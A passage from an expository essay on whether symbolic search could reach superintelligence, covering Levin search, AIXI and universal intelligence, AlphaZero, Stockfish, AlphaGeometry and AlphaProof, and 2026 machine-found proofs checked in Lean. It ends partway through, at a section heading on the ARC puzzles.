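A Turing machine is an idealised computer that only reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following fixed rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, it can calculate anything that a person could by following a definite procedure. Matthew Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, defends a stronger version, that no physical process can compute anything a Turing machine can't. He argues that a quantum computer could simulate any physical system and that an ordinary computer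 can simulate a quantum one, though sometimes exponentially more slowly. An intelligent machine could therefore make a computation more efficient, but it could not go beyond what Turing machines can compute.

A symbolic program can compute anything that a learned system can, including the output of a neural network. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and the stored numbers are 0.5 and −1, the total is 1 − 3 = −2, so the unit outputs 0. A program that manipulates digits by explicit rules can do this sum and billions like it, and get the same answer as the network. It can also train the network, because training is another list of arithmetic instructions.

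Turing placed the thesis "between a theorem and a definition", and the physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding depends on physics that no computer can reproduce. If Penrose is right, though, a neural network on ordinary chips has the same limitation as Deep Blue. Some problems would also remain unsolvable with infinite computing power. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) gives the example of the halting problem. No machine can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

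The Church–Turing argument supports hand-built AI less than it seems to. A program that reproduces a network's arithmetic still depends on numbers that came from training, and it is symbolic only in the loose sense that every digital computer is. The argument shows that a suitable program exists, not that people could write it. With unlimited computing power, however, nobody would have to write it, because a machine could try every possible program.

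### Levin's universal search

Trying programs one after another fails because some of them run forever, and the search would never get past the first of these. Levin search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin devised in 1973, avoids this problem by running all programs side by side. It gives each program a share of the computing time equal to 2^(−l), where l is the program's length in bits. The shares never add up to more than the whole, provided that no program is the beginning of another. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the time. The search checks each answer a program produces and stops when it finds a correct one.

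A single processor can do this in rounds. In round i, it runs every program of length l, up to i bits, for 2^(i−l) steps. In round 3, 1-bit programs run for four steps, 2-bit programs for two and 3-bit programs for one, and each new round doubles these step counts.

If a program of length l solves a problem in T steps, Levin search solves it in at most about 2^(l+1) × T steps, according to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017). The multiplier 2^(l+1) depends on the length of the program, not on the size of the problem. So if the best program for a task takes n² steps on an input of n items, Levin search takes a constant times n² steps, without any knowledge of the subject.

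But the constant is enormous. The next table shows how long it would take to find a program that needs only a million steps to run. It assumes that the computer performs 10^18 steps a second, about the speed of the fastest scientific supercomputers, and that the program gets its basic share of the computing time, 2^(−l). Running the search in rounds could double these times.

| Length of the program | Equivalent in text | Steps needed | Time |
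|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 5 characters | 1.1 × 10^18 | 1 second |
| 60 bits | 7.5 characters | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 days |
| 80 bits | 10 characters | 1.2 × 10^30 | 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | 12.5 characters | 1.3 × 10^36 | 40 billion years |

The 100-bit search would take almost three times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster could find programs ten bits longer in the same time, and ten bits is little more than one character. The core of the General Problem Solver took up 4,700 words of memory, or well over 100,000 bits.

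*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) points out that Levin search also needs a fast way to check candidate answers. That is easy for a combination lock or a formal proof, but nobody can quickly check whether an economic policy is good. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* presents a later method that needs no such check and avoids the huge multiplier. It searches for proofs that a program is correct and finishes within a certain time, and it spends most of its computing time on the program with the best proven time. But finding the proofs takes a fixed amount of time, which *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes as even larger than the multiplier it replaces.

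### AIXI

Many tasks that people use intelligence for have no checkable answer. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter pointed out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has defined those problems precisely. He had proposed a general definition in 2000, as an imaginary agent called AIXI.

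AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI acts, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well AIXI is doing. At the start AIXI knows only that some computer program could simulate the environment. It chooses each action in five steps:

1. List every program that might be the environment.
2. Discard any that would have produced different responses from those AIXI has received so far.
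3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^(−l), so that every extra bit of length halves the weight.
4. Go through every possible sequence of future actions and responses up to some horizon, using the weights to work out how likely each response is.
5. Take the action with the highest expected total reward, on the assumption that later actions will also be the best available.

Suppose AIXI can pull lever A or lever B, and only two programs still fit its experience. In the 10-bit program, only A ever gives a reward, and in the 12-bit program, only B does. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI assigns an 80% chance to A giving a reward and pulls it. If A gives no reward, the 10-bit program no longer fits, and AIXI pulls B from then on, without needing a rule about levers.

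Hutter's formula expresses the same procedure:

```
chosen action = argmax   Σ    max      Σ     ...  max   Σ   [ (r_k + ... + r_m) × Σ 2^(−l(q)) ]
                 a_k    x_k  a_k+1   x_k+1        a_m  x_m                        q
```

- k is the current step, and m is the last step AIXI plans for.
- a_k is the action at step k.
- x_k is the environment's response at step k, made up of an observation and a reward, r_k.
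- q is a program for the environment. The sum covers only programs that would produce all the responses received so far and the future responses under consideration, given the corresponding actions.
- l(q) is the length of q in bits.
- Σ means adding up over all the possibilities, max means taking the highest value, and argmax means taking the action that gives the highest value.

The alternation of max and Σ resembles Deep Blue's minimax search, but AIXI averages over the environment's possible responses instead of assuming the worst one. Hutter notes that AIXI's play approaches minimax if the environment is a minimax player, and that AIXI can also exploit a weaker opponent's mistakes. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. Genewein and colleagues explain that an action that reveals something useful about the environment raises the rewards AIXI can expect later, and the calculation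 already includes those rewards.

AIXI's planning alone would be infeasible in practice. With four possible actions, ten possible responses and a horizon of 20 steps, there are 40^20 sequences, or about 10^32, and AIXI would have to evaluate each one against infinitely many programs.

### A score for general intelligence

Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, turned the idea behind AIXI into a measure that applies to any agent. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define an agent's score as:

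Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition.

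Legg and Hutter concluded that Deep Blue's score would be very low because it does extremely well in one fairly complicated environment and badly in almost all the others. Suppose the shortest program for chess and an opponent takes 1,000 bits. Chess then has a weight of about 10^(−301), so even perfect play could not add more than that to the score. A simple environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand.

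They ranked Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards after each observation. The learner takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It would be terrible at chess, but it could learn simple patterns in many environments. It would miss patterns that depend on its earlier actions, such as when an environment rewards an action only if it differs from the previous one. A version with a longer memory therefore ranks higher.

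The score formalises the breadth that superintelligence requires, but it does not compare machines with people. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would score, since much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, define superintelligence by comparison with large groups of human experts and use the score only as a formal guide. They regard AIXI as the far end of a continuum, which real systems could approach without reaching.

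### A version that could run on a computer

AIXI is uncomputable, so no program can carry out its procedure exactly, however long it runs. One obstacle is the halting problem, because AIXI would have to know which candidate environments never produce a response. A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choice, but nobody could tell when it had settled.

Hutter therefore designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long that take at most t computation steps per decision. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the expected reward. AIXItl first checks every proof up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs it can prove never overestimate their expected reward. For each decision, it then runs all the remaining programs and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate.

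AIXItl runs about 2^l programs for up to t steps each, so each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. The initial search through proofs takes even longer. AIXItl matches or beats every program within its limits if we rank programs by the rewards they can prove they will get. It may miss a program that acts well but cannot justify its actions, or one whose proof is too long.

Hutter first tried scaling down AIXI's own formula, but found the result useless. It would play chess at least as well as any brute-force minimax player limited to t steps, but such a player plays very poorly in any reasonable amount of time. AIXItl instead compares whole programs, so it can use any shortcut that a program of l bits contains.

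### Objections to AIXI

AIXI cannot model itself as part of the world, because it considers only environments that a program could simulate, and no program can simulate AIXI. It therefore cannot represent damage to its own hardware or another agent like itself. Hutter describes a related practical problem. A robot that starts with no knowledge may work perfectly until its battery runs out, when it is too late to learn that it should have recharged. He concludes that such a robot would need some built-in survival skills. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory allows for agents that are part of their environment and for other agents of the same kind.

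The score also depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, because a program's length varies with the language. In a language with a one-bit instruction for chess, chess would carry a very large weight and Deep Blue could outrank the simple learner. Legg and Hutter reply that translating between languages adds only the length of an interpreter, which is small for any reasonable language. But even a 100-bit interpreter can change a weight by a factor of 10^30. Genewein and colleagues accept that this may matter in practice.

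The preference for simple environments is controversial too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify this preference. If the environments we care about are not especially simple, an agent could score highly mostly from environments that don't matter to us. Legg and Hutter could restrict the list to tasks that interest people, but AIXI would then lose many of its optimality guarantees.

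An agent with a perfect score can still fail in some environments. Hutter describes two environments in which the agent's first action sends it permanently to "heaven" or "hell". The action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other, and the agent cannot know which environment it is in. No agent can do well in both, so AIXI is optimal only on average.

These are good reasons not to treat AIXI as a complete account of intelligence or a design for a real machine. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which explains the limits of engines but not how to build a modern one. They suggest that training a large model to predict text may be a practical approximation of AIXI's method of prediction, but say the arguments for this are neither complete nor conclusive.

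### The verdict on the claim in principle

AIXItl is a symbolic search that lists programs, checks proofs and compares numbers, without a neural network. If some program can behave superintelligently and the worth of its actions can be proved, AIXItl will do at least as well by Hutter's measure, once its limits are large enough to include that program and the proof. If no program can behave superintelligently, symbolic search will fail, but so will every neural network that runs on a computer. The claim that symbolic search cannot reach superintelligence even in principle is therefore false, unless no computer can reach it.

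The step-by-step case against symbolic systems rested on the assumptions that more computing power cannot supply missing rules and that the system cannot produce them itself. Both fail with unlimited computing power, because a machine that tries every program will eventually try the ones containing those rules.

Even with unlimited computing power, Deep Blue would still only play chess. AIXI is general because Hutter designed it to accept any kind of observation and to learn from experience. He gave it no knowledge of any subject, and he says it would have to learn practical skills such as using language and interpreting images from scratch. It learns by explicit search instead of by adjusting the parameters of a network. AIXI doesn't support the plan behind Cyc, since it uses no hand-written knowledge.

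### What physics and complexity allow

Real computers have to obey the laws of physics. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated the most computing that all the matter in the universe could have done since the Big Bang. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter that could have affected us so far. The matter has an energy of about ρc² per unit of volume, where ρ is its density and c is the speed of light, and it occupies a volume of about c³t³, where t is the age of the universe. Multiplying the rate by t and ignoring small factors gives:

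operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10^120

The same matter could store about 10^90 bits. By Lloyd's deliberately generous estimate, all computers built by about 2001 had performed roughly 2 × 10^31 operations. Levin search would need 60,000 times as many to find the 100-bit program in the table.

A kilogram of matter computing at the quantum limit could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. It would find the 100-bit program almost instantly, but a 200-bit program would take it more than 90 million years. A computer that had used every operation in the history of the universe could have found a million-step program of at most 378 bits, or about 47 characters. AIXItl would use up the same number of operations on a single decision once its programs could be 399 bits long, even if each ran for only one step.

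These numbers rule out blind search as a practical way to build a superintelligence, but they do not rule out other symbolic methods. The limit can therefore hold in practice even if it does not hold in principle. A superintelligent program might take little computation to run once somebody had it, and the enormous computation here comes from searching with no idea where to look. Hutter conceded that intelligence may depend on information that evolution needed an enormous amount of computation to gather, in which case no short formula would lead to it efficiently.

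Complexity theory, the study of how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, describes another kind of limit. For many problems, including scheduling and finding the shortest route through a set of cities, a proposed solution can be easy to check, but every established method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst cases. Most researchers believe that no fast general method exists, though nobody has proved it. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture of this kind. If a refutation holds up, some of these problems can be solved faster than people thought, though not necessarily quickly.

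Genewein and colleagues also stress that worst-case limits are often a poor guide to ordinary cases. In 2006 William Cook and his colleagues used hand-written search methods to find the provably shortest route through 85,900 points on a microchip, even though there were too many possible routes to try them all.

Worst-case hardness applies to learned systems as much as to symbolic ones. If a neural network could solve every case of a hard problem quickly, its arithmetic would be a fast algorithm, and a symbolic program could follow the same steps. In the cases that come up in practice, performance depends heavily on how well a system guesses where to search, and a system can learn to make those guesses.

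## What changed when search was joined to learning

The game of Go showed how much learned guesses can help search. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but for 18 years after Deep Blue's victory, no program could beat a professional without a handicap.

### Why Deep Blue's method failed at Go

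A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so searching one ply deeper takes about 16 times as much computing even with ideal pruning, compared with six times in chess.

The harder problem was scoring the positions at the end of the search. A chess program can begin by counting pieces, but in Go every stone is worth the same. The score depends on whether groups of stones will survive, and that may depend on a fight thirty moves later. Strong players can often see that a position is good without being able to say why, so programmers had few rules to write down.

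In 2006, Go programmers began using Monte Carlo tree search, which doesn't need an evaluation function. The program plays the game to the end many times with fast, largely random moves, counts the wins, and gives more of its later trials to the moves that have done well. By 2013 the best of these programs could beat a professional with a four-stone handicap, but they had no good way to identify which moves were worth trying.

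### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero choose a move

Bennett (2025) explains in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that search and neural networks have complementary weaknesses. Search gives answers that people can verify, but it requires a lot of computation when there are many possibilities. Neural networks handle huge numbers of possibilities well, but their answers are only approximate. Bennett gives DeepMind's AlphaGo as perhaps the simplest example of a system that combines them.

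David Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo in *Nature* in 2016. They first trained a network on 30 million positions from an internet Go server, until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time. Versions of this network then played each other, and a second network learned from those games to estimate who would win from a given position. The search used the first network to decide which moves to try, and the second, together with quick simulated games, to score the resulting positions. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. It evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in that match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

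AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, dispensed with the human games and the playouts. AlphaZero then applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It has a single network, which takes a position and produces two things: a probability for each move, and a value between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. To choose a move, the program repeats this cycle hundreds of times:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the moves already in the search tree, taking the one with the highest selection score each time.
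2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and run the network on it once.
3. Carry the network's value back along the path and update the average value of each move on the way, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

The selection score of a move is:

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the move so far, and P is the probability the network gave it. N is the number of visits the search has made from this position, n is how many of those went to this move, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus that is large for moves with a high P and shrinks as the search visits them.

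Suppose the search has made 100 visits from a position with three plausible moves, and c is 1.5. The square root of N is then 10.

| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 70 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.20 | 5 | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Move C has the worst average but the highest score, because the search has rarely visited it. So the program tries C again. If the new position is bad, with a value of −0.35, C's average falls to −0.10 and its bonus to 0.43. Its score is now 0.33, and the next visit goes to A. If the network gives a move a probability near zero, that move gets almost no bonus, and the search may never try it. The program therefore avoids most of the 250 branches, but it could also miss a brilliant move that looks absurd.

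When the cycle ends, the program plays the move with the most visits (in training, it chooses at random in proportion to them). The visits also provide the training material. In the example, the network gave the moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the search spent 70%, 25% and 5% of its visits on them. Since the search has looked ahead, its proportions are usually the better guide. Training therefore adjusts the network to reduce this error:

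error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the final result of the game (+1, 0 or −1), v is the value the network gave the position, π is the share of the search's visits each move received, and p is the probability the network gave each move. The error falls as the network's value gets closer to the real result and its probabilities get closer to the search's visit shares. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

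Lighthill objected in 1973 that people had supplied the heuristics in every successful program. AlphaZero learned its own, starting from the rules and random play. It also kept improving itself for much longer than Eurisko did, though it changed only the weights of its neural network and not its code.

Silver and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that after nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against the hand-built Stockfish 8. It won 155, lost six and drew the rest. It won 91% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero at Go. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million.

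AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, but used much more computation to judge each one well. Evaluating one chess position took over a billion multiplications, by a rough count from the network's published size, so AlphaZero almost certainly did more arithmetic per second than Stockfish. Its nine hours of training also used about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

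### Stockfish drops its hand-written rules

The programmers of Stockfish soon combined the two approaches. In 2018 Yu Nasu had designed a small network for shogi programs that ran quickly on an ordinary processor. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can adjust the previous position's totals instead of recalculating them. Stockfish 12 adopted such a network in September 2020, and its developers reported that it won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous version. The early networks learned to predict the scores that Stockfish's own searches gave to positions.

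For a while Stockfish kept its old evaluation function alongside the network. The developers removed the old function in version 16.1, released in February 2024, and Stockfish 18, from January 2026, still relies on a network to score positions. Its long-standing rival, Leela Chess Zero, is an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish searches with alpha-beta and Leela with a descendant of AlphaZero's tree search, but both use trained networks to score positions.

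The strongest chess programs no longer use hand-written evaluation, which Deep Blue relied on, but Deep Blue's search method has survived. This is close to what Sutton's "bitter lesson" would predict, except that Stockfish's search still contains many refinements designed by people.

### How much comes from search and how much from learning

AlphaGo Zero provides a rough way to separate the effects of search and learning. Silver and colleagues rated the full program at 5,185 Elo points. When it simply played the move its network rated highest, without looking ahead, its rating was 3,055, close to that of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui. On about the same scale, Crazy Stone, one of the best Monte Carlo search programs before AlphaGo, rated about 1,930. Learning without search was therefore far better than the older search with little learning, but adding search to the network raised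 its rating by another 2,130 points. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program.

These figures understate the importance of search, because the bare network had learned from millions of games in which the program searched before every move. The best-known attempt to play chess without searching also relied on search during training. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on ten million human games. Stockfish, a chess program that searches, had scored every legal move in every position, taking a twentieth of a second for each. The finished model scores each legal move once, without considering the opponent's replies, and plays the move with the best score.

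The chess model built by Ruoss and colleagues reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was only 2,299, so the higher figure alone makes the model look stronger than it was. It also sometimes played aimlessly in positions it had already won, and Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to help it choose when several moves were almost certain to win.

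The experiment shows that a network can learn much of what a search program finds and use it without searching. It doesn't show that chess skill can arise without search, because the model learned from about 15 billion scores that Stockfish had produced by searching. Producing them would have taken one processor some 24 years.

### Geometry: a model proposes and rules deduce

In chess and Go, the symbolic half of a hybrid system is a search through moves. In mathematics it can be a search through proofs, and there the computer can also check whether the answer is right.

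AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University published in *Nature* in January 2024, proves theorems about points, lines and circles. Its symbolic deduction engine applies written rules of geometry until it can derive nothing new. The engine often fails to reach a proof because the proof needs a point or line that isn't in the original diagram. A language model then suggests one, and the engine starts again.

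In one school theorem, triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If the engine can derive nothing useful from the triangle alone, the model might suggest adding D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so they are identical in shape and size, and their angles at B and C must be equal. Choosing D takes some imagination, but the rest of the proof follows from the rules.

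Too few human proofs existed in a suitable form to train the model. Trinh and colleagues instead generated random diagrams, had the engine derive facts about them, and traced each fact back to what it depended on. If a proof needed a point that did not appear in the fact being proved, that point became an example of a useful addition. This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, nine million of which involved an added point or line.

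The system was tested on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The engine solved 14 by itself and 18 with hand-written rules for adding points. With the language model it solved 25, while an average gold medallist would solve 25.9. Wu's method, reported as the best earlier program, solved ten.

Wu's method, which the mathematician Wen-Tsün Wu developed in the 1970s, is purely symbolic. It turns a diagram into equations and checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows. In the same triangle, let D be (0, 0), B be (−1, 0), C be (1, 0) and A be (x, y). The statement that AB equals AC becomes 4x = 0, and the statement that AD is perpendicular to BC becomes 2x = 0. Dividing 2x by 4x leaves no remainder, so the second statement follows from the first. Real problems produce far larger equations, but the division is still mechanical.

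A few months later, Shiven Sinha and colleagues found in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* that people had underestimated Wu's method. It solved 15 of the 30 problems on a laptop, with a limit of five minutes each. Combining it with existing deduction methods raised the total to 21, almost the level of a silver medallist, without any learning. Adding it to AlphaGeometry raised that system's total to 27. In late 2025, Boyan Duan and colleagues solved 28 with a deduction engine and hand-written heuristics for adding points, again without a neural network.

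So AlphaGeometry is weaker evidence for the necessity of learning than it first appeared. Olympiad geometry is a small subject with an exact language, so people can still write excellent heuristics for it. The later researchers also knew which 30 problems they would face. But neither Wu's equations nor Duan's heuristics are useful outside geometry, whereas people can train a model to guide a prover in any subject with a suitable formal language.

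### AlphaProof and the Lean proof checker

Lean is a programming language in which people can write almost any mathematical statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks each step against basic logical rules and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow. Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
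  obtain ⟨x, hx⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨y, hy⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨x + y, by rw [hx, hy]; ring⟩
```

The top line states the theorem. The next two use the fact that a and b are even to write them as x + x and y + y. The last line states that a + b is twice x + y, and Lean confirms this by algebra. If somebody changed x + y to x − y, Lean would reject the proof.

DeepMind's AlphaProof treats writing a proof in Lean as a game. The position is what remains to be proved, a move is a line of Lean, and the program wins when nothing remains. As in AlphaZero, a network suggests moves and estimates how promising a position is, a tree search explores them, and the network learns from the proofs the search finds. To give the network enough practice, DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into some 80 million Lean statements. Many were bad translations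 but still valid exercises, because Lean could check whether AlphaProof had proved or disproved each one.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A second version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, which is a silver-medal score and one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

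### General models write proofs that Lean checks

Language models that wrote ordinary mathematical prose were well behind at that point. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) judged that their success was mostly limited to high-school problems like those in the AIME, an American contest easier than the IMO. Months later, an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 IMO, enough for gold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (2025), it wrote its proofs in plain text, without code or mathematical software, and three former medallists marked them. OpenAI described it as a general reasoning model not trained specifically for the olympiad. It scored higher than the 2024 hybrids without using a symbolic component, though on a different year's problems.

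Lean then became more important for a different reason, as AI systems began to produce proofs faster than people could check them. Its kernel uses what the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls an older style of computation, "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless". Lean took part in every step of AlphaProof's search, but in most of the 2026 results a general model seems to have found the argument first and then translated it into Lean.

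One example is OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down in a finite time. The paper concludes that it could, based on a proof by OpenAI's system. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the system's agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and check it in Lean.

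On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, the equivalent of three hours' thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results listed in *OpenAI Math* (Fortnow, 2026) include one on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard even to solve approximately, and a faster way to multiply large matrices.

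Most of these results do not have a formal proof. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error that ruined one argument and a construction used in two other papers. OpenAI also revised another fourteen manuscripts. The withdrawn papers came from a group that had no Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), expected most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority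 that had not been formalised. He was also sceptical about how OpenAI obtained the results, and says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that claims about solving problems with one agent and one prompt are unverified until others can use the model.

Several other results of 2026 do have complete formal proofs:

- Ten results that OpenAI published in August came with Lean proofs containing no "sorry", the word Lean uses for a missing step, as Quartz (2026) reported.
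- OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, dates from 18 October, and its Lean version from the next day, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026).
- The company also published a Lean version of its argument against the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Inc. Russia says that three specialists agreed to review it, including two who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999.
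- For Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, a Lean proof of about a million lines supports the claim that the theory is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists checked that its statement matched the problem. But Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* notes that the 1,147-page prose version was still unpublished, and that the proof does not address the second half of the official problem.

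The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's Claude model, written as 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day, volunteers had compiled the code and run the proof through several independent checkers. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two tools also confirmed that the final theorem exactly matched the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that a team at Anthropic later cut the proof to about 76,000 lines.

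On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result about the Navier–Stokes equations, in which the flow breaks down without any outside force on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that their proof could not yet be fully verified because it depended on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

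Lean checks only that the code proves the statement in its top line, so comparing that statement with the original problem was essential. Lean also doesn't check that the accompanying paper gives the same argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match its paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, so the mismatch probably affects the explanation and not the result. Lean can't determine whether an idea is new, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

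Levin's universal search could in theory find formal proofs, but a blind search would take far too long to reach even the shortened Riemann proof, which has tens of thousands of lines. A learned model made the difference by predicting which steps were worth trying, with no change to the checker or the rules of logic.

### Learned systems that still do one thing

AlphaZero remained a narrow system even with learning. DeepMind trained a separate network for each of its three games. The chess network has 4,672 outputs, one for each type of move from each square, and none of them represents a move in Go. DeepMind also had to supply the rules of each game. MuZero, a successor from 2019, learned to predict the consequences of its moves and used those predictions in its search instead of supplied rules. It mastered the same three games and 57 Atari video games, again with separate training for each.

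The claim about scope therefore holds for AlphaZero as well as Deep Blue. Another thousand hours of chess would make AlphaZero better at chess but leave it unable to play draughts. The mathematics systems had a wider scope but were still specialised. AlphaGeometry could not even represent a problem about prime numbers, and in 2024 neither it nor AlphaProof solved the two olympiad problems on combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

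AlphaZero showed that a search program can learn its heuristics instead of depending on people for them. This works wherever the rules are exact and the program can check whether it has succeeded, as in board games and formal proofs, but not in running a hospital or settling a border dispute. The models that produced the mathematical results of 2025 and 2026 could already write, program and answer questions on thousands of subjects, and that breadth did not come from self-play.

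## Where general ability has come from since 2020

Today's models get their breadth mainly from training on text. A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a piece of writing continues. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that one such network, without separate training for each task, could translate, answer trivia questions, do sums and write simple code, a range no hand-built system has ever had.

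### One training objective, many skills

Training starts with an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code, divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network reads a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then looks at which token really came next and calculates an error:

error = −log(probability the network gave to the correct token)

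If the network gives the correct token a probability of 50%, the error is 0.69, and at 90% it is 0.11. Training adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the error and repeats this for hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

A network that has learned some arithmetic will do better at predicting what follows "17 + 25 =", and one that has learned some French will do better on a bilingual web page, even though the objective doesn't specify either skill. The network doesn't have room to store all the text word for word, but it can reduce its error further by learning procedures that work for many passages, including passages that weren't in its training data.

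In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI put a few solved examples in front of a new problem and let GPT-3 continue the text, without changing its parameters. The full network, with 175 billion parameters, got about 80% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion parameters, trained on the same text, got under 10% right. When the researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of these problems, they found only 17, so the larger network was not just recalling the answers.

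Extra computing power therefore gave GPT-3 an ability to add that the smaller version almost entirely lacked, without anyone writing rules for addition. Deep Blue could not have gained a new skill this way. The extra computing power had to go into training, because running the finished smaller network on a faster machine would have sped up its answers without making them more accurate.

Developers have trained later models further, using people's ratings to make the answers more helpful and, since about 2024, relying heavily on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers can be checked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) says both kinds of training produced the company's new model, and claims the best results anywhere in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. That is OpenAI's own assessment, but nobody disputes that one model can now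 attempt all of these.

### What the ARC puzzles test

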